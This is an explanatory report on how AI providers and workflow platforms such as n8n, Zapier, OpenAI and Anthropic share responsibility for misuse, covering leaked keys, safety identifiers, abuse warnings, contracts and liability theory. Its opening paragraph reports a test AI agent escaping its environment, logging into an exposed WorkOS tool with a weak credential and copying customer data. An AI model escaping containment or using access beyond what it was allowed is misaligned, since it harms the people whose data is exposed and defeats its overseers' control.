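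WorkOS supplies login systems to other companies. Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* explains that a security researcher was testing the ARTEX framework when the agent escaped its test environment. The agent found an internal WorkOS tool on the open internet, logged in with a weak credential and took sales and customer-support data, but no AI keys. It first gained access on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on 30 October, after the agent had finished copying records in bulk. WorkOS acknowledges that the tool had no rate limit. The company had to investigate and repair its systems, and its customers' contact details and conversations were exposed.

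After WorkOS announced the incident, the researcher contacted the company, supplied technical evidence and confirmed deleting the data. Holding an end user responsible worked fairly well here because the user was honest, but the agent had still been able to reach WorkOS's data for five days.

Whoever pays for an AI account usually bears the cost of a stolen key first, but someone else may end up covering it. According to the OECD's incident monitor in *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026), Zeabur's founder promised to compensate users after the company's August breach. Read and McCarthy report that Zeabur suffered another breach in October and is closing because of it. Customers may therefore do better to set a spending limit than to count on compensation.

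### Fast replacement of keys

The owner of a key that may have leaked has to cancel it with the company that issued it, because deleting the exposed copy doesn't stop the key from working. The company behind LiteLLM, a widely used tool for AI developers, accidentally published a file containing a master key in May 2026. It removed the file but left the key active. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that an attacker used the key in October to take control of LiteLLM's code stores. The attacker then distributed a version of the tool that stole users' credentials, and developers downloaded it about 49,000 times.

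If the payroll firm uses one key in 12 workflows, cancelling it after a leak stops all 12 until someone enters a new key in each, so a manager may understandably want to wait until the evening. Giving each workflow its own key makes replacement less disruptive and lets the firm tell which workflow leaked a key, though the firm then has more keys to track.

Workflow platforms face the same danger as the hosting companies. On 4 December, Voiceflow, a platform for building AI agents, said someone had exported customers' project data, which might include API credentials. While still investigating, Voiceflow recommended replacing the affected credentials, according to its notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Important Security Incident Notification* (2026).

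When customers use their own model keys, the model provider can identify them more easily, but the platform has to hold their keys, so one break-in can expose many. A customer who uses n8n's prepaid credits has no model key to steal. If a thief takes over that customer's n8n account, the loss is limited to the credit balance, unless it refills automatically.

### What recipients' organisations can do

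A recipient's organisation controls its own computers, though it cannot inspect the sender's workflow or cancel its keys. It can set an alert for contact with unauthorised platforms, as Cisco Talos suggests, instead of blocking n8n's whole domain. Talos also recommends an alert for heavy traffic to workflow platforms from an unexpected part of the network.

Suppose an accountant at a company that does not use n8n clicks the OneDrive link. One visit creates too little traffic to trigger an alert based on volume, but it would trigger an alert based on connections to n8n. If security staff respond within minutes, they may be able to disconnect the computer before the attacker uses the remote-management tool.

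If the company does use n8n, an alert that treats the whole domain as authorised would miss the visit. The company could instead authorise only its own account's address, so that the alert would still catch a connection to "monicasue".

This stricter rule would produce more false alarms, because the tracking images in some marketing emails also load from n8n, even if nobody clicks. Staff who receive dozens of harmless alerts a day may start to dismiss them, much as users dismiss approval prompts. Staff could prioritise connections followed by a download.

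Cisco Talos also urges security teams to share the addresses, malicious files and control servers they find. A phisher can quickly open another account or alter the file, so these details soon go out of date, but they may protect other people who received the same batch of emails. Reporting the page to n8n could help more, because n8n can take it down for everyone.

A large company can do all of this, but a restaurant with one laptop and no security staff has to rely mostly on its mail service to block the email.

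## Passing user identities and abuse warnings between companies

The company that notices misuse often doesn't know who is responsible, and may need that information from another company that hasn't noticed the misuse. When people pay for a model with n8n's prepaid credits, for example, all their requests reach the model provider under n8n's account, so thousands of unrelated people look like one customer. If one of them asks for ransomware, the provider can either refuse the requests it recognises and let the rest through, or cut off everyone using the account.

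A platform can reduce this problem by telling the provider which requests come from the same user, without revealing who the user is. Companies can also warn each other about abuse they find.

### How a safety identifier works

The platform hashes its own reference for a user, such as account number 48213. Hashing always turns the same input into the same code, and the code is hard to reverse. The platform attaches the code to every request it sends for that user. The provider cannot tell whose code it is, but it can group the requests and assess them together. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the code, and later requests carrying it return an error. The platform can then match the code to account 48213 and decide whether to close the account.

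Suppose a platform has 10,000 customers who each send 50 requests a day through its OpenAI key, and one man uses 40 of his to ask how to grow a dangerous virus. If the platform doesn't send user identifiers, OpenAI receives 500,000 requests a day from one account and can't tell whether the 40 alarming ones came from one determined person or 40 curious students. OpenAI warns the platform. If the platform can't find the man and his requests continue past the usual seven-day warning period, the other 9,999 customers lose access to GPT-5 too.

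Identifiers make an abuser easier to detect, because OpenAI can see that 80% of the requests under one code are alarming. It can then block that code without affecting the other customers.

User codes help much less when no single request looks wrong. A scammer's 5,000 friendly emails about payroll software look as harmless under one user's code as under the platform's account. But if a restaurant later reported one of the emails to OpenAI, and OpenAI found the text in its logs, the platform could use the code to identify which customer to investigate.

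### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them. Its *Safety best practices* advises platforms to hash a username or email address, or to send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. Blocking by session ID is unreliable because a visitor may get a new one by coming back later.

Platforms have a strong reason to send OpenAI user identifiers, because without them a cybersecurity suspension can apply to the whole organisation. But OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations, so identifiers do not protect a platform that keeps tolerating abuse.

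A platform that offers both text and live voice also has to send the code separately in each, because OpenAI does not carry it over from its text services to its live voice service. If the platform leaves it out of voice requests, they arrive unlabelled.

Anthropic has an equivalent optional field. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the platform should send an opaque code for the user, with no name, email address or phone number, and Anthropic may use the code to help detect abuse. The document does not promise that Anthropic will block only that user.

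Anthropic is also testing a more detailed system, in which the platform registers each customer and receives an ID to attach to that customer's requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* lists the details a platform can supply, including the customer's country, sign-up date, account status and hashed email address. If the platform resells Claude to another company, it can also give that company's real name.

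These details could reveal patterns that codes alone would not. If 200 customers with similar prompts had all signed up on the same morning, Anthropic would have reason to look more closely. But platforms can omit any detail, and Anthropic acknowledges in *User Profiles* that it does not verify what they report. The life-science platform that evaded Anthropic's rules could have invented a plausible history for every user.

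Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security firm that uses Claude through another company's platform has to prove its identity to Anthropic directly. The firm asks the platform for an enrolment link, then applies to Anthropic. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for defensive work and two weeks for authorised attack testing, though decisions on attack testing currently take longer. It does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model freely for security work, so a workflow platform cannot get one approval that covers all its customers.

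### Gateways

Some platforms reach models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to many model providers. This adds another layer of customers. The payroll firm may send a request to a workflow platform, which passes it to the gateway, which passes it to OpenAI.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the company's gateway forwards the same code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, using whichever field the provider expects. If the first provider is unavailable, the gateway sends the request and the code to another. OpenAI and Anthropic could then receive the same code for the same person, and could in principle compare their records for that code.

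OpenRouter combines the code a platform supplies for each user with its own hashed identity and never forwards the original code. If the platform supplies no code, all its users share one identity, so a provider that blocks one user can affect the platform's whole account.

OpenRouter also lets companies keep a register of their users and mark some as inactive, but this does not block those users' requests, so a platform cannot enforce a ban through the register alone.

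### What the workflow platforms send

n8n supports safety identifiers in at least one of its blocks. The settings in n8n's *OpenAI Chat Model* include a safety identifier, but only if the person building the workflow switches from OpenAI's older interface, the default, to its newer one. n8n's *Text operations* describes another way to call OpenAI's models and lists no such setting. Flowgear, another platform for connecting business software, added the identifier as an optional input, according to Flowgear's *OpenAI ChatGPT Responses Call v1*.

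These settings are designed for a builder whose workflow serves other people. If the payroll firm runs a public chatbot on its own OpenAI key, it can give each visitor a code, so one visitor's abuse is less likely to shut down the chatbot. The settings do little to catch a dishonest builder, who can leave the field blank or enter a new code each time.

An honest builder can also send the wrong identifier by mistake. If a workflow processes several items together, n8n's chat model block takes a value such as the identifier from the first item only. If the firm collected 50 visitors' questions and had the model answer them all in one run, every request would carry the first visitor's code, and OpenAI could block that visitor for something dangerous the thirtieth asked. This would not happen in a chatbot that starts a separate run for each message.

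When customers use n8n's prepaid credits, n8n itself would have to add the code, and it is unclear whether it does. n8n tells customers that the provider does not receive their identity or account details, but this would probably still be true if n8n sent a hashed code. It is also unclear whether Zapier, Copilot Studio or Make, another workflow platform, send codes with requests made through their own accounts. They have good reason to, because one customer's misuse could otherwise interrupt the service for all the others.

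n8n would also have to choose what each code represents. Everyone who works in the same n8n Cloud account shares one credit balance. One code for the whole account would be simple, but a block caused by one employee would stop the entire office's workflows. A code for each person would be more precise, but a scheduled workflow has no current user. n8n could then use the workflow owner's code, although someone else may have written the offending prompt.

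### Privacy

Hashing an email address hides it from someone who doesn't know it, but anyone who has the address can hash it too and compare the results. If n8n and Zapier hashed addresses in the same way, OpenAI would receive identical codes for a person who used both. It could then connect an extortionist's activity on the two platforms, but also that of an honest customer who had kept the two accounts separate on purpose.

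A platform can prevent this by adding a secret value before it hashes the address, or by hashing a random account number instead. Either seems a better default for most platforms, though it gives up some ability to track abusers. Neither method hides what the customer writes, and a sales prompt containing the payroll firm's name and the salesperson's signature identifies both better than the code does.

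### New accounts

Blocking a code works only while the user keeps that code. If LearnWorlds had created a code for each account, the phisher who opened 570 trials there would have had 570 codes. A code made from the email address would also change if the phisher used a new address for each trial.

OpenAI leaves this problem to the platform. It advises platforms to have users register and log in, and says asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. The platform could also base the code on something harder to replace, such as a verified business registration, but many customers don't have one.

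n8n limits the damage in another way. Its free trials include a small amount of credit for models, and n8n does not let people buy more until they move to a paid plan. Each new trial therefore gives an abuser only a little free use of the models, though someone with 570 trials could still accumulate a fair amount.

When a customer uses their own key, the model provider already has their account and payment details, so it does not need a code from the platform. It may also check the customer's identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company is introducing identity and business checks for a few uses, and may require one as part of routine platform integrity checks.

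An agent-builder platform may never learn that a model provider has banned one of its users. If OpenAI closes a scammer's account, n8n may see only that the OpenAI block has started to fail, which would also happen if the customer hadn't paid the bill. The scammer can then connect another model and continue.

### Wrongful blocks and appeals

A mistaken block can be very hard to correct. Suppose a toxicology student uses a study app built on GPT-5, and OpenAI blocks the student's code after a series of questions about poisons. The student is the app's customer, so they may have no OpenAI account from which to complain. Even if the app's staff persuade OpenAI that the questions were innocent, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual code.

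The app could give the student a new code, but OpenAI expects platforms to stop blocked users from returning, and the app could lose its own access if it were wrong about the student. Since the student pays only $20 a month, a cautious company would probably leave the block in place or move the student to another provider's model.

OpenAI's cybersecurity suspensions are easier to correct because they are temporary and customers can contact support if they believe OpenAI has made a mistake. A platform could do this for a user whose safety identifier OpenAI had suspended. But the user would depend on the platform to make the case, and the platform has less reason to do so when the identifier limits the block to that user and protects its other customers.

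### Warnings between providers and platforms

OpenAI's warning email gives the platform a chance to investigate before its customers lose access. If the platform sends identifiers, OpenAI promises "more actionable feedback" about violations, but it does not say what the email will contain. With a code and a time, n8n could probably find the workflow within minutes.

Without a code, n8n would have to search its customers' run records for the cause. It deletes Starter customers' records after seven days, which is also OpenAI's usual deadline. If the suspicious requests were already a few days old when the email arrived, n8n could lose the evidence before the deadline.

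Warnings could also go from the platform to the provider. When n8n closes an account over a fake OneDrive page, it has evidence that OpenAI may lack. If n8n shared it, OpenAI could check what else that customer had asked its models to do. Anthropic's user profiles include an account status, which a platform could presumably use to show that it has suspended someone. OpenAI's identifier is only a code, so the platform would have to explain the suspension separately.

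### WhatsApp and OpenAI

Companies also warn each other when they have no customer in common. Meta and OpenAI have described several such exchanges, including joint action in 2025 against a scam centre in Cambodia.

OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes the scam. People in Britain received text messages that offered high pay for trivial work and directed them to WhatsApp. Those who responded were then sent to a "mentor" on Telegram. The work included liking social media posts. An offer of more than $5 for a single TikTok like was a clear warning sign, because some sellers charge less than $10 for 1,000 likes. The scammers told people how much they had supposedly earned, then asked for a deposit. In one message, they told a potential victim to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and send it to an unnamed merchant.

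OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts used to write some of the recruitment messages and to translate conversations between Chinese and other languages, including English, Spanish and Swahili. It could not see the whole scam from these accounts. For instance, the introductory WhatsApp and Telegram messages did not appear to come from its models. But an OpenAI investigator had received one of the text messages on their own phone, which helped the company connect the activity it saw in ChatGPT to the rest of the scam.

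Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) describes what appears to be the same scam. WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI disrupted it and linked it to the Cambodian centre. Meta explains that scam centres often move people between services so that each company sees only part of the scam. This scam used text messages, ChatGPT, WhatsApp, Telegram, TikTok and cryptocurrency.

Meta and OpenAI do not explain who approached whom, what information they exchanged or how much money the action saved. Meta reports that WhatsApp banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. That total covers WhatsApp's work against scam centres generally, so it does not measure what the cooperation with OpenAI achieved.

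A later case better shows what each company could contribute. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a WhatsApp group in which an "investment expert" appeared to be talking to several investors. The scammers had written every part and translated the conversation from Chinese in a single block. The accounts looked like separate people to someone in the group, but the translation was strong evidence that they were not. WhatsApp removed the group.

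The scammers then produced messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. OpenAI could therefore see how the scammers responded to WhatsApp's ban and that they were still trying to keep their victims. OpenAI cites such attempts to restart as one reason for companies to keep sharing information after the first ban.

OpenAI has both sent and received leads about scams. It reported in February 2025 that it had shared its findings about a romance scam with other companies, and that Meta had then investigated where the scam came from. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI reported that a lead from WhatsApp had prompted it to investigate a network that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The network very likely originated in Cambodia and probably operated in or around the city of Poipet. OpenAI banned the network's ChatGPT accounts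 and sent indicators to other companies and the authorities.

Indicators are details that help another company recognise the same operation, such as phone numbers, web addresses or cryptocurrency accounts. OpenAI does not name the companies that received its indicators, so it is unclear whether any of them was a workflow platform. If n8n received a scam's payment address, it could search the workflows it stores for that address and find customers who were sending it to victims, but it could not search self-hosted copies of n8n.

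### Why companies do not share more

An indicator of a real crime can implicate an innocent account holder. For example, if Anthropic had circulated the details of the account whose key the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole, other companies might have cut off the victim of the theft.

People who carry out a scam may be victims themselves. OpenAI found signs that some workers in the Poipet network were there against their will, including records of debts and conversations about escape. Sharing the scam's web addresses and payment accounts with other companies would put these workers at less risk than sharing their names.

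A model provider sometimes has little to share. If a customer uses OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. It could tell another company that it had found serious fraud, but it would have no message or web address to help that company find the rest of the operation. If the scammer is a platform's customer, OpenAI may know the scammer only by a code, so police who want a name would have to ask the platform.

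Commercial interests may also discourage sharing. A workflow platform may not want to give OpenAI a list of its customers, since OpenAI sells agents that do similar work. The platform may also worry that OpenAI will count the abuse it reports as violations by the platform itself. OpenAI could reduce that worry by promising not to penalise platforms for abuse they report and stop.

Data-protection law may restrict what companies can exchange, though Meta and OpenAI do not mention it as an obstacle in their accounts of these cases. Someone at the receiving company also has to read the warning. Meta and OpenAI have investigators who can follow up a lead, but a small platform may have only a support inbox.

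Exchanges between investigators are useful against scam centres, which often try to start again after a ban, giving companies time to act on what they learn. They are less useful against an attacker who can go from one stolen credential to control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Companies could save time by exchanging indicators automatically, but if they also closed accounts automatically, one company's mistake could cut an innocent customer off from several services before anyone checked it.

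## How contracts and acceptable-use policies assign responsibility

Contracts largely determine whether a company may share a warning about a user or close an account in response to one. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* with businesses, for instance, lets OpenAI share information about a suspended customer's abusive content when reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. Contracts also specify who must supervise end users and who pays if a victim sues.

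Who contracts with whom depends on whose model key the workflow uses. If the payroll firm pays for its model with n8n's prepaid credits, the model provider has a contract with n8n, and n8n has a contract with the firm. If the firm enters its own key, it has separate contracts with n8n and the provider. The restaurants that receive the emails are not party to any of these contracts.

Each company also has an acceptable-use policy, the part of its contract that lists forbidden uses and what the company may do about them.

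### What model providers require of platforms

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement makes a business customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through an application the customer has built. If a swindler writes pitches through a platform that uses its own OpenAI API key, OpenAI can therefore hold the platform responsible, even if nobody there knew. OpenAI can ask the platform to suspend the swindler's account, and may suspend it itself if the platform is slow. But OpenAI can't close accounts on a platform such as n8n, so it could block only access to its own service.

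Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. Read literally, this includes activity by someone using stolen credentials, so the company whose key the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks would be responsible to Anthropic for their requests. The customer must answer reasonable requests for information about who it is and how it uses Claude.

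Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies directly to people who use products built on Claude, many of whom have probably never read it. It also forbids giving access to anyone Anthropic has banned. A platform could easily break this rule by accident, because Anthropic may never tell it about the ban.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company calls businesses and individuals that access Claude through its API "operators". By accepting Anthropic's policies, they take on responsibility for ensuring that people use Claude appropriately on their platforms. Anthropic acknowledges that operators often don't watch conversations as they happen, and that some run automated pipelines with no human user.

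The payroll workflow is one of these pipelines. If it runs on n8n's credits, the operator seems to be n8n, which has thousands of other workflows to consider. If it runs on the firm's own API key, the firm is the operator, so a fraudulent owner would be responsible for supervising himself.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) similarly make users responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, and require users to set suitable limits for the agents and review their actions. These requirements are sensible for an honest firm whose agent might email the wrong people, but a fraudster could fully comply with them by checking each fraudulent email before it is sent.

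### Who compensates whom

Business contracts often include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider sues. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers promise to cover claims related to their applications, their content or any use that breaks the agreement. OpenAI's main promise in return covers only claims that its services infringe intellectual property, such as copyright.

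Suppose a platform paid OpenAI $200,000 over the past year, and a swindler used the platform's key to defraud restaurants. If the restaurants sued OpenAI and won $3 million, the platform would owe OpenAI the $3 million plus legal costs, because the agreement doesn't cap indemnities. If OpenAI instead breached the agreement and cost the platform $3 million, the platform could normally recover no more than the $200,000 it had paid that year, and nothing for lost profits, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted deliberately. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current agreement to 1 January 2026 and reports that it keeps the 12-month cap.

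Anthropic's customers agree to indemnify it against claims about their inputs and about uses that break its rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, deliberate misconduct or violation of the law. This is somewhat narrower than the indemnity OpenAI's customers give, which has no such exception. Anthropic's indemnity to its customers, like OpenAI's, covers only intellectual property.

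These indemnities give platforms a financial reason to check their users, but the incentive is probably weak because it depends on a victim tracing the fraud to a model provider, suing and winning. A small platform might also go bankrupt before it could pay $3 million.

OpenAI uses a more direct incentive for copyright. It withdraws its protection against claims over a model's output if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features, or combined the output with other companies' products. The second condition would cover almost any workflow that passes text from a model to Gmail. OpenAI could in principle apply similar conditions to measures that matter more for fraud, for example by suspending a platform sooner if it has ignored safety features.

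### What n8n and Zapier forbid

n8n's *Customer Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and Zapier's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) cover much the same ground, but some of the differences would matter in a real case.

| Subject | n8n | Zapier |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access and scanning | Bans attempts to get into other people's systems or accounts, including by automated enumeration (trying many possibilities to find valid accounts or machines) | Bans cyber attacks of any kind |
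| Spam | Bans unsolicited messages that break the applicable law | Bans these, and also unsolicited messages sent without the recipients' permission |
| Phishing | Bans it as an example of exploiting people's age, disability or circumstances | Bans it alongside impersonation and faking the origin of a message |
| Evading model safeguards | Bans jailbreaks, prompt injection and other ways around safety filters | Bans the same, and also probing the filters for weaknesses |
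| Multiple accounts | No rule | Bans opening several to get around limits, and signing up with throwaway email addresses |
| Enforcement | Can ask for a fix, suspend with or without notice, or end the contract under its terms | Can ask for a fix, or suspend or close the account with or without notice |
| Reporting to authorities | Will report child sexual abuse material | Reports apparent child sexual abuse material and may report other suspected crimes |

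Whether the payroll firm may operate could depend on each platform's spam rules. n8n's rules follow the law in each recipient's country, but Zapier's require the restaurants' permission, so the firm's business model seems to break Zapier's rules.

n8n's wording on phishing is odd. Read literally, it covers tricks that exploit a person's age, disability or social and economic circumstances, so it might not cover a fake OneDrive folder sent to a healthy, well-paid accountant. n8n presumably means to ban all phishing, and could also rely on its requirement that workflows comply with the law. Clearer wording would still leave less for a suspended customer to argue about.

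Neither n8n's policy nor Zapier's specifically mentions searching for vulnerable systems. An extortionist who searches Shodan for servers with a known flaw could argue that he has broken neither policy, because he has not yet tried to enter any of them. Anthropic's stricter policy forbids discovering vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, but allows authorised tests and research on one's own systems. However, as with the model providers' own checks, the company enforcing the rule usually can't tell whether the owner agreed.

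Both platforms also forbid passing off AI-written material as human. The dating-app studio would clearly have broken this rule. The payroll firm might break it too, if a model writes the emails and a salesperson signs them. Many ordinary marketers do this, and neither platform is likely to suspend them all, so the rule mostly gives the platforms a convenient reason to suspend someone they already suspect of something worse.

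Zapier's written policy covers repeat offenders better than n8n's. It has a rule on multiple accounts, which a phisher who opened 570 trials to get around Zapier's limits would break before sending anything. n8n's policy has no equivalent rule.

### How the AI suppliers' rules reach the end user

n8n makes its hosted AI features subject to the acceptable-use policies of its AI suppliers and links to a list of them. Zapier revised its policy in October 2025 to incorporate its suppliers' rules, including those of the companies that provide its language models. A Zapier customer who objects has one remedy, which is to stop using the service immediately.

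The customer has therefore agreed to more than the platform's own rules. The payroll firm's emails might comply with n8n's rule on spam because they are lawful, yet break Anthropic's, which forbids spam without limiting the ban to illegal messages. Suppliers also change their rules. ConductAtlas gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date of Anthropic's current policy, months after n8n last updated its own, so a customer who read all the rules in the spring would be relying on an outdated version.

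Importing the rules lets n8n suspend a user Anthropic complains about for breaking Anthropic's policy, without having to show that they also broke one of n8n's own rules.

n8n's import clause does not apply to self-hosted customers. n8n makes those who connect an outside AI service responsible for following that service's rules directly. For someone using a commercial model this changes little, because they had to accept the provider's terms to get a key. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine may have no AI service to answer to. n8n's own bans on hacking, phishing, spam and jailbreaks still apply to them, although n8n has no way of seeing what they do.

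### The right to request an audit

n8n's answer to this blindness is its right to request an audit, on written notice, when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious violation.

Suppose a bank reports that scam emails are coming from a server at a logistics company that runs its own copy of n8n. n8n writes to the company, which searches its workflows and finds that an employee has been running the scam at night. This audit works well because the company has records, wants to keep its licence and did not know about the scam, though a letter asking it to investigate might have worked just as well.

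If the company itself is running the scam, the notice gives it time to delete the workflow and run records. n8n reserves the right to request the audit, but its policy doesn't specify what happens if the customer refuses. n8n could perhaps end a paid contract, and the customer might then lose support and paid features, but the free edition would keep running. Someone who downloaded that edition without giving a real name might never receive the notice.

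The audit clause also depends on someone else noticing the abuse first, because the usage statistics n8n receives from self-hosted copies would rarely provide reasonable grounds for an audit by themselves.

### The shared-responsibility model

Cloud companies have long divided responsibility differently, under what they call the shared-responsibility model. The cloud company protects the buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer protects its own data, passwords and settings. The customer's share depends on what it rents. A business has to install security updates itself if it rents a bare server, but not if it uses a hosted email service.

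Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers. The AI platform layer includes the model, the computers that run it and the filters on its inputs and outputs. The application layer is the software people use to access the model, including its connections to data and other tools. The usage layer covers people's behaviour, including who has access, what training they get and which uses their employer allows. Microsoft is responsible for most of the first two layers in a finished product such as its Copilot assistant. A customer that builds its own application takes on more of the application layer, and one that runs its own model on rented machines also takes on much of the platform layer. The customer always has a large share of responsibility for the usage layer.

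This division of tasks works well when the payroll firm is honest, because both the firm and Microsoft want to keep intruders out. If an intruder gets in through a flaw in Microsoft's servers, Microsoft has to repair it. If the intruder guesses an employee's weak password, the firm should have required a stronger one.

This model of responsibility fits misuse poorly because it divides the work of protecting the customer, while misuse is harm that the customer does to other people. If the swindler uses strong passwords, restricts access to his two accomplices and trains them carefully, and Microsoft keeps its servers secure, then both have done their part and the scam still runs. The model leaves the swindler to govern how people use the AI, and it doesn't include the restaurants.

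Microsoft's filters protect outsiders to some extent, since an AI model that refuses to write ransomware spares potential victims. Microsoft's responsibility model is also useful in cases of hijacking and dishonest employees, where the customer is a victim or at least wants to help. To cover dishonest customers, it would need another layer that sets out who checks new accounts, who watches outgoing messages and who handles complaints from recipients. The AI Agent Index found that platforms offer some optional guardrails, which have the same limitation because the customer decides whether to use them.

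### Bargaining power

A small platform that wants to offer GPT or Claude generally has to accept the provider's standard terms. Anthropic can change its business terms 30 days after posting the new version, or immediately if the law has changed. Its Usage Policy allows for contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission, but a five-person automation company is unlikely to get similar treatment.

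Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 members of the country's legal community to discuss who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. Its paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), reports that the group considered contracts an efficient way for companies to agree on their duties and allocate risk in advance. But the group worried that stronger parties would disclaim responsibility and that each company would pass the risk to the next, until it reached end users who could neither understand nor prevent it. Singapore and some other countries limit such disclaimers by law.

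IMDA's group was mainly concerned with agents that behave unexpectedly, so it usually pictured the end user as an honest person with a faulty product. In cases of deliberate misuse, the end user may be the swindler. Making him responsible is fair, but it helps nobody if he has disappeared with the money. The outcome is then unfair to the small platform, which may owe OpenAI an indemnity it could not negotiate, and to the restaurants, which did not agree to any of the terms.

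The platform can require customers to use their own model keys, so that each customer makes the promises to OpenAI directly. This removes much of the platform's exposure under OpenAI's agreement, but the platform then has to store keys that thieves want. A large platform may also get better terms by threatening to move its customers to another provider.

### Recipients and undetected violations

Ordinarily, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule called privity. A restaurant owner who loses money to a scam run on n8n therefore generally can't sue n8n for failing to enforce its ban on phishing. The owner would need another legal basis, such as negligence or a statutory duty that contracts cannot remove.

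Even n8n's customers could not easily demand enforcement, because n8n "may, in its discretion" act on a violation. Zapier, similarly, "may investigate". Neither company's policy commits it to look for violations or to respond to a report within a certain time. Of the two policies, only n8n's provides an email address for reporting violations.

Some companies promise more elsewhere. Zapier moderates calls to the models it supplies, and Anthropic states in its Usage Policy that a dedicated team detects and monitors violations. Neither commitment includes a deadline. Cloudflare says it responds in under an hour to reports of phishing it hosts, which is much more useful to a victim. A workflow platform could make a similar statement about pages on its own domain.

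A ban has little effect on misuse that nobody detects. The phishers that Cisco Talos found on n8n had presumably accepted its terms with one click when they signed up.

Dividing the work among companies makes misuse harder to detect. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that effects in an AI supply chain can come from the combination of parts, which makes it hard to determine who contributed to a problem. In the payroll scam, each company could check its own part against its own policy and find nothing wrong. The agreements make the platform responsible to OpenAI or Anthropic for all of a user's conduct with the model, but don't give it access to the mail service's complaints or the bank's fraud reports.

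### Acting without a court

Companies can reply that a contract is useful because it lets them stop a scam quickly, even if it doesn't compensate victims. n8n can suspend an account over a suspected violation, and Anthropic can do so if it reasonably believes that a customer or one of its users has broken the rules. Neither has to prove fraud in court, identify the swindler or work out which country's courts should hear the case. When SentinelOne shared its research on AkiraBot, OpenAI could disable the spammers' API key under its own terms. A lawsuit against unknown people who could have been anywhere would have taken far longer.

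Specific rules are easier to enforce. If a policy forbids emailing strangers without permission, a junior employee can check a workflow against the rule and pause it if it breaks the rule. Enforcing a ban on "harmful conduct" would require a more senior person's judgment and probably lead to an argument with the customer. Specific rules also help honest customers find out, before building a workflow, whether it is likely to get them suspended.

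A mistaken suspension can do serious damage. If Anthropic wrongly suspends a platform, every customer relying on the platform's key loses access to Claude, and Anthropic's terms exclude liability for the resulting losses. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice before a suspension, though it can skip notice where necessary. It also promises reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem, and Anthropic makes a similar promise about restoring access. n8n's and Zapier's policies describe no way to appeal, so a suspended payroll firm would have to write to customer support and might not get a reply before the next morning's payroll run.

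## Who can prevent misuse at the lowest cost

Contracts tend to leave responsibility with the party that has the least bargaining power, which may not be able to prevent much misuse. Legal scholars and economists have proposed assigning responsibility to the party that can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. For example, if n8n can remove a phishing page for $50, while the people who receive the link would have to spend a total of $50,000 to protect themselves, n8n would be responsible for removing the page.

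### The main theories

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, popularized the term "cheapest cost avoider" for a party in n8n's position. In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff used the idea to argue for strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm even if it was careful. A court would only have to decide which party was best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court would not need to work out which precautions were worthwhile. If n8n had to pay for every phishing page on its domain, it would decide for itself whether scanning pages was cheaper than compensating victims.

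A negligence rule, by contrast, requires the court to judge the precaution. The best-known test comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. He gave no figures, but held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

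To apply the formula to a workflow platform, using invented figures, suppose one new account in 2,000 is abusive and does $10,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is then $5 per account, so a check that costs $2 per account would be worthwhile if it caught every abuser and suspended no honest customers. If it catches only half of the abusers, it prevents $2.50 of harm per account. If it also wrongly suspends 1% of honest customers, at a cost of $100 each, its full cost rises to about $3 per account, and the platform would do better without it.

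Strictly speaking, the cheapest cost avoider in a fraud is the swindler, who could prevent the harm at no cost by staying honest. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar answer by looking at causes instead of costs, holding that whoever builds an agent is responsible for acting on the model's replies and that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't settle who else should have to prevent the harm.

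Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit the misconduct but could have prevented it, such as the accountants of a fraudulent company. He set four conditions:

- Practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoer.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act.
- The gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer would like to go elsewhere.
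- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

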